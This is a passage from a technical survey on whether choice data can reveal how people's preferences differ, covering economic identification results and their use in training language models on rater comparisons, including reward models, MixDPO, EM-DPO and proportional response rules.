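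This comparison is valid only if the price difference comes from costs. A seller sets prices with customers' tastes in mind, so prices may differ because tastes do. If the median caller's taste for calls is 20% stronger in the second market, the true ratio is 50% (0.6/1.2), and the observer would underestimate how fast the value of extra minutes falls. A cost difference unrelated to tastes changes the prices without changing the median customer's type.

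When products have several features, it is less clear who the median customer is. Aryal defines the median bundle as the point with the smallest average distance to everyone's purchases, then matches customers of the same rank across markets. But these ranks can change even when every customer responds in the same way. Suppose one customer buys 100 minutes and 100 texts, a second buys 300 minutes and 100 texts, and a third buys 200 minutes and 130 texts. The third customer's bundle is the median. If texts become cheaper and everyone sends three times as many, the median moves to 200 minutes and about 358 texts, but the third customer sends 390 and is no longer at the median. The matching therefore requires both that customers buy more of what they like and that the cost change preserves these distance-based ranks.

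### Separating whole utility functions

A more general approach allows each type to be a whole utility function. In *Identifying Heterogeneity in Economic Choice Models*, Fox and Gandhi (2009) call a model finitely separable if, for every finite set of possible types, there is a menu and a set of outcomes A such that exactly one of those types would choose an outcome in A from that menu. When this holds and menus vary independently of type, the data identify any distribution with finitely many types, including the number of types, their utility functions and how common each one is.

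To prove this, suppose two different distributions predict the same choices from every menu. Separability implies that, for some menu and set of outcomes, exactly one of the types whose shares differ chooses an outcome in the set. Any other types that choose an outcome in the set have the same share under both distributions. The two distributions therefore predict different frequencies for the set, which contradicts the assumption.

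For a single product that people either buy or don't, the condition is easy to check. Suppose a person's type is the most they would pay. In any finite set of types, only the highest type buys at a price between the two highest values. Prices must therefore range over all the values people might have. In the insurance example, someone who doesn't mind risk and someone who never looks make the same choice at every price above $25, so prices in that range can't distinguish them.

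When types are whole functions, a handful of menus is usually not enough, because two types may make the same choices from all of those menus and differ elsewhere. Menus generally have to vary over a continuous or at least dense range. Fox and Gandhi note that many of their results need only menus described by rational numbers.

Having some menu that separates each pair of types is also not enough to identify the distribution of types. Ann, Ben, and the low and high types from the one-dimensional account of their incomes make four types, and any two of them choose different incomes under at least one of the two tax rates. But at each rate, two of the four types choose each income that occurs, so no income identifies a single type. This is why a population split equally between Anns and Bens has the same distribution of incomes at each rate as one split equally between low and high types.

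A third tax rate would help if everyone had isoelastic utility. If people kept 65 cents per dollar, Ann would earn about $39,900 and Ben $41,100, while the low and high types would earn $36,200 and $45,300. Larger groups can need more rates, and no fixed number is enough for every group.

Without the isoelastic formula, even a continuous range of tax rates would not be enough, because a single low type could still explain the lower earner's choice at each rate. So part of what the isoelastic model identifies comes from its formula, not from the menus.

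## Anonymous comparisons of two responses

An insurer knows which of 30 bundles each household bought. A developer who trains a language model on comparisons usually knows much less, because each label comes from an unnamed rater who had to pick one of two responses. If 70% of the labels favor response A, the raters may be wavering or split into fixed camps, but many may also have had no preference and picked one because the form required it.

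### Three meanings of disagreement

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these explanations the labels can rule out. In their model, a rater who compares A and B prefers A with some probability, prefers B with some probability, and otherwise has no strict preference. These probabilities depend on the rater's type. The difference between the first two is the rater's lean, which runs from −1 (always prefers B) to 1 (always prefers A). Three numbers then describe the group:

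- m, the average direction, is the average lean.
- t, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across raters.
- a, the non-binary mass, is the average probability of having no strict preference. It covers ties, refusals and responses that a rater finds impossible to compare.

Raters without a preference still have to choose, and the model assumes that they toss a fair coin. Take a rater with lean d who has no preference with probability n. This rater picks A with probability (1 − n + d)/2 + n/2, which is (1 + d)/2, so n cancels. Each label comes from a newly drawn rater, so the labels are independent and each one favours A with probability

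(1 + m)/2

Nothing else about the group affects the data. The labels therefore identify m, which is 0.4 when 70% of them favour A. Unless the raters are unanimous, the labels do not identify t or a, but they do limit them:

a ≤ 1 − |m|

t ≤ 1 − a − m²

If a rater has no preference with probability n, the size of their lean is at most 1 − n. Averaging over raters gives the first limit. The lean is between −1 and 1, so its square is no larger than its size and is also at most 1 − n. The average squared lean is therefore at most 1 − a. That average equals t + m², which gives the second limit.

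Every combination within the limits is possible. If all raters are alike, t is zero. If a share a of raters never has a preference and each of the others always gives the same answer, t reaches 1 − a − m². Mixing these two populations gives every value of t in between without changing m or a.

In the 70/30 case, *a* can take any value up to 0.6, and *t* any value up to 0.84 − *a*. The table shows the four extreme cases, which all produce the same labels.

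| Population | a | t | Raters who contradict themselves if asked twice | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.24 | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0.6 | 0 | 42% | 60% |

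Showing raters more pairs doesn't solve the problem. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any permitted values of m, t and a for different pairs can occur together in one population. Each new pair identifies its own m but provides no information about t or a. A second price schedule helped in the postal model because one utility function and one number per customer linked the choices under both schedules, but this model has no such link between pairs.

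The right response to disagreement among raters depends on its source. A developer might average the labels if the disagreement is noise, personalise the system if raters form groups with stable, differing preferences, or ask a better question if many raters have no preference. If two populations produce the same labels but need different actions, any rule that uses only the labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

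### Asking twice and allowing abstention

An observer can identify t by asking each rater to make the same comparison twice, provided the rater's two answers are independent draws. If a choice of A scores 1 and a choice of B scores −1, the product of a rater's two scores is on average the square of that rater's lean. The average product over all raters is therefore m² + t. The observer already knows m, so subtracting m² gives t.

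Equivalently, t is twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. In the 70/30 case, two different raters disagree 42% of the time in every population in the table. Identical noisy raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, so t is zero. When raters belong to fixed camps, they never contradict themselves, and t is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84.

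The formula relies on the independence assumption. If half of the noisy raters remember their first answer and repeat it, only 21% contradict themselves, and the formula gives t = 0.42 even though the raters are all alike.

Even perfect repeats identify only the variance of the lean, not its whole distribution. Suppose m is zero and nobody lacks a preference. In one group of raters, half pick A 75% of the time and half pick B 75% of the time. In another, an eighth always pick A, an eighth always pick B, and the rest are equally likely to pick A or B. In both groups, 37.5% of raters contradict themselves. A third answer from each rater would not distinguish the groups, but a fourth would.

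A "no preference" button identifies *a* directly, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B gives *m*. The button is needed to distinguish raters who waver between A and B from identical raters who usually have no preference, because both groups contradict themselves on 42% of repeated comparisons. Repeats are still needed to tell wavering raters from fixed camps, since neither group would use the button.

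The button also prevents a more basic error. Undecided raters may not split evenly between the two responses. If they tend to pick the longer one, for instance, the labels no longer identify even m. When 70% of labels favour A, m could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. It is −0.3 if 30% of raters prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the 70% with no preference all pick A.

Some ambiguity remains even with both additions. A single button doesn't distinguish a tie from a refusal, though separate buttons could. Raters may also disagree persistently because they have different values or because they read the instructions differently, and t is the same in both cases.

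Saravanan and colleagues test the method on 360 simulated questions of three kinds, which are mostly noise (t and a both 0.02), stable splits (t = 0.35) and missing preferences (a = 0.35). All three kinds share the same values of m. For each question, a rule chooses averaging, personalising or asking again. The baseline, which has only anonymous labels, always chooses averaging, so it is right for exactly a third of the questions. Rules that add only repeats or only abstention choose between two actions, so they can be right for at most two-thirds. A rule needs both repeats and abstention to distinguish all three kinds.

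The simulated raters follow the model exactly, so the experiment tests the formulas and not how real people answer. It also suggests that the method needs many repeat pairs per question. Even with 64, the largest number tried, the standard error of t is about 0.12. A question counts as a stable split if its estimated t exceeds 0.15, so about one in seven noisy questions would still be misclassified.

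### What one score learns from mixed raters

Many developers fit a single reward model regardless of why raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. The paper shows that the learned scores follow the Borda count, but this result does not establish how far the Borda order can depart from the order of average utility.

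The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while each low-income user gains 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of users prefer the response that leaves it out, so the reward model scores that response ln 4 (about 1.39) higher.

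If low-income users gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4. The labels would be identical in both cases, so no method that sees only comparisons can get the order of average utility right in both. (The averages assume that a unit of utility means the same for both groups.)

The two orders can differ even when the majority is right about every pair. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Suppose the 60 value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the 40 value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average utilities are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. In every pair, most raters choose the response with the higher average utility, yet the reward model ranks B above A.

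*Distributional Preference Learning* also proves that the learned order matches the order of average utility if each response's utility varies independently around its own average, with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition if students disagree much more about the grant than about ordinary advice. Shirali and colleagues (2025) ask how to align one system with several types of user when extra information about the raters may be available. For example, it helps to know that two labels came from the same user.

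Borda count also rewards misreporting. If the 60 raters who favour A falsely say that they prefer C to B, the scores become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, so A wins. A developer with anonymous labels could not distinguish these answers from honest ones.

As a partial remedy, *Distributional Preference Learning* trains models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

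probability of preferring A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% share fixes only the ratio inside the brackets, at 0.52. The gap could be 1 with a combined spread of 1.9, or 10 with a spread of 19. To separate gap from spread, the model relies on comparisons with other responses and on the assumed normal shape.

The paper tests this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility for models trained only on helpfulness judgments, 77% for those trained only on harmlessness judgments, and 53% for a model trained on both without labels to distinguish them. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the first percentile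 of its estimated utility distribution reduced this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points.

Even so, a wide distribution does not show that the raters have different values, because the paper also counts random errors of judgment as hidden context.

### From choice shares to strength of preference

A share of choices can measure the strength of a preference only if mistakes become rarer as the difference between the responses grows, and the analyst has to assume how quickly. Reading a larger gap between two reward scores as a stronger preference relies on the same assumptions. The table shows how much stronger a preference appears to be than one that produces a 70% share, under three assumptions about the noise.

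| Share choosing A | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 5.4 | 4.4 | 44 |

If the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, huge errors occasionally occur, so people choose A 99% of the time only if the difference in value is enormous. Without noise, the share choosing A is the share who prefer it, whether weakly or strongly.

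Data can test these assumptions to some extent. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time with logistic noise, 85.3% with normal noise and 80.8% with Cauchy noise. Distinguishing the first two would take many thousands of comparisons. Passing the test wouldn't prove that raters share one set of scores, because a population with fixed rankings and no noise could produce any share between 40% and 100% for A over C.

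### MixDPO and the distribution of preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, allow the strength of preference to vary. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a reference model is. If Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, then

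probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

A larger β means raters pick the higher-scoring response more reliably. DPO fixes β, here at 0.1. MixDPO instead draws it from a lognormal or gamma distribution and learns the distribution's parameters during training. This is a simple mixed logit, a logit choice model whose coefficients follow an estimated distribution.

Both distributions allow only positive values of β, so the model assumes everyone agrees on which response is better. It can represent a fixed 70/30 split only as one population that picks the worse response 30% of the time. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

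They train two small language models on three datasets and compare the trained models with the same models before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the newly trained model's response.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
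| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gamma version does best on PRISM, which has over 1,500 raters and many contentious prompts, but it loses 11 and 17 percentage points on Anthropic HH. The largest gain on PRISM, 11.2 points with Pythia-2.8B, is also uncertain. In the paper's appendix, DPO scores 58.7% instead of 51.1% and the gamma version scores 64.0%, which reduces the gain to 5.3 points.

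The learned variance of β falls quickly on Anthropic HH and stays higher on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preferences vary within each dataset. Anthropic HH had only about 115 raters, so its raters may be more alike. But its prompts cover a narrower range of values, so the lower variance could reflect the prompts as much as the raters.

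The distribution of β doesn't show whether people differ, because MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison without using the rater's identity. Suppose Δ is 1 and β is equally likely to be 0.2 (careless) or 4 (careful). Perhaps half the raters are always careless and half always careful, or every rater is careless half the time. Either way, 77% of the choices favour A and MixDPO fits them equally well. Only repeated comparisons by the same raters would distinguish the two cases. If each rater made the comparison twice, 27% would contradict themselves if carelessness is a stable trait, and 36% if it varies independently each time.

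Some evidence also suggests that the gains don't depend on learning anything about the raters. On PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, a lognormal distribution fixed in advance wins 63.5% of comparisons in the appendix, while a learned distribution wins 61.0% at the learning rate used for the main results. Averaging over β changes how strongly each comparison affects training, and this alone may help.

### Bounds on the size of groups

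Anonymous comparisons can still put an upper limit on a group's share of the population, if the analyst assumes that raters don't make random errors. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every rater has a fixed, strict ranking of all the responses, and groups raters by first choice. Raters always choose their top-ranked response in comparisons that include it. The share of raters who rank a response first therefore can't exceed that response's lowest win rate against any other response.

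In the example with 60 and 40 raters, A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other responses, B wins 40% against A, and C never beats B. So at most 60% of raters can rank A first, at most 40% can rank B first, and none can rank C first. These bounds add up to 100%, so each response's share of first choices must equal its bound. Usually the bounds add up to more than 100%. For example, if every pair of three responses splits evenly, each bound is 50%, and any one response could be the first choice of half the raters or of none.

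Kim and colleagues use these bounds to make a system's answers more proportional to its raters' views. Their rule produces each response with a probability proportional to its bound. In the example, the system would answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, whereas a system that maximised the Borda-based reward would always answer B. With this rule, the false reports that made A win under Borda count would raise C's bound to 40% and reduce the probability of A from 60% to 43%.

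The looser the bounds, the less proportional the result can be. When all three pairs split evenly, each response gets a probability of one third, which is at least two-thirds of its group's true share. With M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its true share in every population.

Kim and colleagues test the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The bounds average 18.9%, although the true shares average 5% because there are 20 films. The rule still gives every film at least 49% of its group's share, while standard reward maximisation gives some groups' favourites nothing. But viewers prefer the rule's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward maximisation.

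The bounds fail if raters make mistakes. Suppose everyone ranks A first but picks the wrong response 10% of the time. A then wins 90% of its comparisons, which the method takes to imply that at most 90% of raters rank it first. In the 70/30 case, the method would produce two groups of 70% and 30% even if all the raters were identical and noisy.

Stronger assumptions can turn the bounds into exact shares. Kim and colleagues relate their bound to earlier work by Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) on learning populations of preferences from pairwise comparisons. Suppose three responses differ only in length, with 100, 300 and 700 words, and each rater picks whichever is closer to their ideal length. If 30% of raters prefer 100 words to 300, then 30% have an ideal below 200. If 80% prefer 300 words to 700, then 80% have an ideal below 500. The 300-word response must therefore be the first choice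 of the 50% whose ideals lie between 200 and 500. Without the assumption about length, that share could be as high as 70%.

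## Choices from three or more options

A developer could show raters three or more responses instead of two and record each rater's favourite. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank three options, a, b and c. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank a first and the other half rank it last, and each half is evenly divided on whether b or c is better. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so no number of two-way comparisons can distinguish them. But when people choose from all three options, a is the favourite of a third of the first population and half of the second.

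The third option helps because a person picks a from the full list only if they prefer it to both b and c. Choices from pairs show how common each preference is, and choices from all three options show how often the same person holds both. Among people who prefer a to b, two-thirds also prefer a to c in the first population, and all of them do in the second.

### What each menu size adds

Ouaguenouni and colleagues collect these shares in a "plurality matrix", which has a row for every menu of two or more options. Each row gives the share of people who would choose each option from that menu. The matrix has four rows for three options and 32,752 rows for 15. The approach assumes that people answer without error and that adding an option doesn't change how they rank the others (discussed in a later section).

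The paper then works out how large the menus must be to calculate various measures of disagreement. One measure is the variance of an option's rank, which is high when some people put the option near the top and others near the bottom. Write p(ab) for the share who prefer a to b, and p(abc) for the share who choose a from a, b and c. The variance of a's rank is

Σ p(ab)[1 − p(ab)] + Σ [p(abc) − p(ab)p(ac)]

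The first sum runs over all rivals b, and the second over all ordered pairs of different rivals b and c. With 15 options and an even split in every pair, the first sum is always 3.5. If all rankings are equally common, the second sum is 15.2 and the variance is 18.7. If half the people rank a first and half rank it last, the second sum is 45.5 and the variance is 49.

Choices from menus of three can also fail to distinguish two populations. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that, for any menu size, two populations can make the same choices from all menus up to that size but different choices from a menu with one more option. One of their examples shows how hard a split in the population can be to detect. Out of 15 options, 19% of people rank a first, 19% rank it last and 62% rank it eighth, with the other options in random order. The variance of a's rank is again 18.7. The table shows how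 often people choose a.

| Options on the menu | All rankings equally common | a first, eighth or last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 21.2% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 19.0% |

The first difference appears with five options, and the gap would exceed the usual margin of error only after about 4,200 answers to one such menu.

Longer menus also need more raters, because there are more menus to cover. For ten options, the paper's formula gives about 74,000 raters to estimate every pairwise share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, if each rater sees one pair. For menus of three, it gives about 230,000. These are worst-case figures, and rankings can reduce them because a rater who ranks five options reveals their favourite in each of the 26 menus those options can form.

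### When pairs are enough

Two common assumptions make the longer menus unnecessary. One is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It gives each option a strength v, and people choose option a from a menu with probability v(a) divided by the total strength of the options on it. Choices from pairs determine the ratios of the strengths, and those ratios determine the choice probabilities for every menu. If every pair splits evenly, all the strengths are equal, so each of three options gets a third of the first choices.

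The other assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a known line, such as length, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. An option's share of first choices is then the difference between two pairwise shares, as in the earlier example with responses of 100, 300 and 700 words. If b lies between a and c and every pair splits evenly, half the people must rank a first and the other half c, leaving nobody who ranks b first.

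So the same pairwise shares imply three-option shares of a third each under one assumption, and a half, zero and a half under the other. A developer can't tell from pairs alone which assumption is right, but choices from one menu of three could refute either. In the population where half rank a first, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, which fits neither. Ouaguenouni and colleagues add that analysts seldom know the line in advance.

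### Two populations that no menu separates

With four options, even a complete plurality matrix may not identify the population. Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Suppose a and b are long responses, c and d are short ones, and each pair has one formal and one casual response. Everyone prefers long responses to short ones.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the raters rank | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
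| The other half rank | b, a, d, c | b, a, c, d |

If a menu contains both a and b, each gets half the choices, and if it contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. Choices from the only other menu, c against d, split evenly. The two populations therefore choose in the same proportions from every menu. But in Population 1 each rater prefers one tone at every length, so one tone setting per rater would work. In Population 2 every rater wants one tone in long responses and the other in short ones.

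Asking raters for their second choice as well wouldn't help. Everyone's top two on the full list are a and b, and a menu of three can't show a rater's preferences within both pairs. The developer would need raters to rank all four options.

Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains the failure by drawing each ranking as a route. The route starts at the full list and drops the favourite, then the next favourite, until nothing is left. Choices from all the menus determine the share of people who travel along each leg. For instance, the share who rank c third, behind a and b, is the share who choose c over d, minus the shares who choose c from {a, c, d} and from {b, c, d}, plus the share who choose it from the full list. The data don't show how the legs join up. In Fishburn's example everyone passes through {c, d}. Half arrive by dropping a and half by dropping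 b, and half leave by dropping c and half by dropping d, but the data don't show how many of those who arrive by dropping a then leave by dropping c.

Turansick derives an exact test from this. The choice data fit only one distribution of rankings unless the population contains two rankings that have the same top few options but order both those options and the remaining ones differently. No two rankings of three options can do this, so with three options the distribution is always identified. With four or more, it is never identified if every ranking occurs in the population.

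This means choices that fit Plackett-Luce perfectly also fit other populations, because the model gives every ranking some probability. Suppose there are four options, and people choose each option on a menu equally often, whatever the menu. All 24 rankings may be equally common, or nobody may hold abcd or badc, while abdc and bacd are each twice as common as each of the other 20. Turansick shows that whenever choices don't identify the distribution of rankings, they don't identify which rankings people hold either.

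Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, generalize Fishburn's example. They take two rankings with the same set of options at the top and exchange their lower parts, which turns abcd and badc into abdc and bacd. They prove that two populations make the same choices from every menu only if a series of such exchanges, each involving some share of the people, turns one population into the other.

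### Ruling out rankings in advance

An analyst can restore uniqueness by assuming that some rankings don't occur, but the assumption has to be strong. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, which supply 17 independent choice shares, too few to determine the 23 unknown population shares of the 24 possible rankings. Chambers and Turansick prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that an identified model of n options can allow at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings.

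| Options | Possible rankings | Most an identified model can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

Identification can fail even below the limit, since Fishburn's example needs only four rankings. It also depends on which rankings the analyst rules out. For example, if the only possible rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, each has a different favourite, so first choices from the full list give each ranking's share.

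Under a popular restriction called single-crossing, the analyst puts the options in a known order and assumes that people can also be lined up so that whenever one person prefers the earlier of two options, everyone after that person does too. This guarantees a unique answer, but the answer can depend on the order the analyst chooses. In Turansick's application to Fishburn's example, both populations fit the data equally well, but only Population 1 satisfies the restriction if the order is a, b, c, d, and only Population 2 does if it is a, b, d, c.

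Limiting the number of types can also make the distribution identifiable. Caradonna and Turansick cite a result by Manzini and Mariotti (2018) that two-type populations can be recovered except in special cases. Fishburn's even split is one of those cases. If 60% of raters hold abcd and 40% hold badc, no other mix of two rankings produces the same choices, but a mix of three does: 20% abcd, 40% abdc and 40% bacd. So the analyst would have to know that there are only two types.

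### Three responses with known features

These negative results treat the options as unrelated items. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) instead describes each response by known features, such as its length or relevance. A rater's type is a list of weights β, one for each feature, and a response's score for that rater is the weighted sum of its features. The rater chooses with logit probabilities based on these scores.

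Pairwise choices still can't identify the distribution of weights in this model. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, they split evenly on every pair of responses, whatever β is. More generally, equal numbers of raters with opposite weights look the same in pairwise data as raters with zero weights. For example, suppose length is the only feature, and short, medium and long responses score −1, 0 and 1. In one group, 70% of raters have a weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2. In the other, 40% have a weight of 2 and 60% have a weight of zero. Both groups split the same way on every pair.

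| Choice | 70% want long, 30% want short | 40% want long, 60% don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Long over short | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Long, from all three | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| Medium, from all three | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| Short, from all three | 27.1% | 20.6% |

No pair of lengths separates the groups. The menu of three does, because raters with strong tastes in either direction avoid the medium response.

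A little algebra shows why this works in general. If two responses differ in length by a small amount z, the share who choose the longer one is about

1/2 + z × (average weight)/4

The further terms involve only cubes and other odd powers of the weights, so the average of the squared weights, which measures how strongly people feel in either direction, never appears. If three responses have lengths −z, 0 and z, the share who choose the middle one is about

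1/3 − z² × (average squared weight)/9

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from Fox and others (2012) that extends this to the whole distribution of weights. One choice per rater is enough if there are unlimited raters and every menu has at least three responses. The features must be able to vary freely in every direction around zero, and raters' weights must be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. Very large weights must also be rare enough that the averages of all powers of the weights determine the distribution, as they do for normal and exponential distributions, for example.

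The theorem is consistent with Fishburn's example because scores that depend on known features link a rater's choices across menus. In the example with tone and length, a simple weighted sum would exclude Population 2, since a rater with a positive weight on formality prefers the formal version at any length. If the model also included a feature combining formality and length, Population 2 would be possible again, and the developer could distinguish it from Population 1 only by showing responses with many different amounts of each feature. Real responses may have thousands of relevant features, and the finer details of the distribution depend on very small differences in shares.

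### Recovering the types in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose an algorithm, EM-DPO, which assumes a finite number of types and trains one language model for each. It alternates between two steps. First, it estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, based on how well each model predicts that rater's choices. Then it updates the types' shares and retrains each model on all the data, giving more weight to raters who are more likely to belong to that model's type.

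For example, suppose two types currently have equal shares. If the first type's model gives a rater's choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives it 0.4, the rater belongs to the first type with probability 67%. Three such choices raise this to 89%. The developer has to pick the number of types, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

To test the value of a third option, the paper simulates raters who each have one of three personalities and make one choice, picking a phrase that suits them. The first two personalities have exactly opposite weights and each make up 30% of raters. The table shows how often the best available model for each personality predicts its preferences. Guessing would give 50%.

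| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helps with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but leaves most of the gap to the models trained with known types. For the third personality, a single model for everyone does slightly better than either version of EM-DPO. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in each answer, since choosing a favourite from three options compares it with two others instead of one. The simulated raters follow the logit model exactly, which real raters may not do.

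### How many options several types need

Without known features, each type can have its own unrelated strengths for every option. Three options are then no longer enough to identify even two types. In both populations below, raters follow Plackett-Luce and give b and c equal strength.

| | Share of raters | Chance of choosing a from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% | 20% |
| | 80% | 50% |
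| Population 2 | 60% | 33.3% |
| | 40% | 60% |

In both populations, a comes first in 44% of rankings, second in 32% and third in 24%, and b and c appear in either order equally often. The two populations are therefore indistinguishable even with one complete ranking from each rater.

The same construction works for any number of types. Suppose each type has its own strength t for option a and a strength of 1 for every other option. A rater then picks a over s rivals with probability t/(t + s). With 2k − 1 options and 2k different values of t, there is one more unknown share than equations, and the solution always splits the values into two populations of k types that produce the same rankings. So identifying the model with k types for all possible strengths requires at least 2k options. This argument doesn't show that 2k options are enough.

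Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, derive a lower minimum for an easier problem, in which the analyst sees choices from one menu and wants to know only the types' shares. There must be at least as many options as types, and it must be possible to assign each type a different option that it sometimes chooses. For example, vegans and meat-eaters can be assigned different dishes if at least one dish contains meat.

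Even when this condition holds, we still need to know how each type behaves. Suppose 70% of diners order the vegan dish, and vegans always order it. If meat-eaters order it half the time, 40% of diners are vegans, but if they order it a quarter of the time, 60% are.

### Rankings and strength of preference

First choices from lists identify at most a distribution over rankings. One anonymous answer per rater isn't enough to distinguish fixed rankings from rankings that change from moment to moment, however long the menu is. Saravanan and colleagues found the same for pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues can separate stable weights from momentary noise only because they assume the noise is logistic.

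Rankings also leave out how much people care, as pairs did in the Pell Grant example. Suppose half the raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Everyone values their favourite at 10 and their last choice at 0, so always showing a or always showing c gives an average value of 5. If everyone values b at 9, it is the best response to show to everyone. If everyone values b at 1, it is the worst. Raters who choose without noise would make the same choices from every menu in both cases.

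Lotteries can reveal the difference. An analyst can offer raters either b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Raters who maximise expected utility take b if it is worth 9 to them and the coin toss if it is worth 1, and varying the odds would show what share of the population values b at each level. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews the general theorem that choices between lotteries are compatible with at most one distribution of expected-utility preferences. The paper extends this to people who dislike disappointing outcomes. But Turansick cites a proof by Lin (2020) that uniqueness fails if the analyst weakens the independence axiom, a central assumption of expected utility theory, to an axiom called betweenness. Measuring strength of preference with lotteries therefore requires knowing how people treat risk, and in the insurance data many households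 did not seem to follow expected utility.

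## Repeated choices by the same person

Fishburn's two populations choose in the same proportions from every menu, but a developer who knows who gave each answer can tell them apart with two questions. In Population 1, the raters who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in Population 2 they prefer d to c. Likewise, an observer who followed Ann and Ben individually through the tax change would see which of them responded strongly.

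With enough choices linked to the same person, the developer can work out each person's preferences separately and then count how many people have each kind. How well this works depends on how many choices each person makes and what those choices can reveal.

### What one person's choices reveal

Suppose someone always prefers more money, and an experimenter asks them to choose between pairs of amounts from $0 to $100. After a thousand answers, the experimenter may still not have offered any amount below $1 or above $99. A continuous utility function that rises from $1 to $99 and then falls so sharply that $100 ranks below $0 would fit every answer. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves that, whatever the person's true preference, an experimenter who accepts any continuous preference that fits the data may get closer and closer to concluding that the person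 is indifferent between everything. In that case, the fitted utility zigzags between the tested options, so near any two options there are others that it ranks the opposite way.

The problem disappears if preferences must follow an objective order, such as more money over less. If the true and fitted preferences are both continuous and follow the order, every preference that fits the answers converges to the true one as the comparisons fill in the range of options. But Chambers and colleagues point out that such an order is unreasonable for distinct objects like school places, because everyone would have to rank them alike. It is unreasonable for the tone or political slant of a model's responses for the same reason. A developer therefore needs some other restriction, such as a short list of features that determine each rater's preferences.

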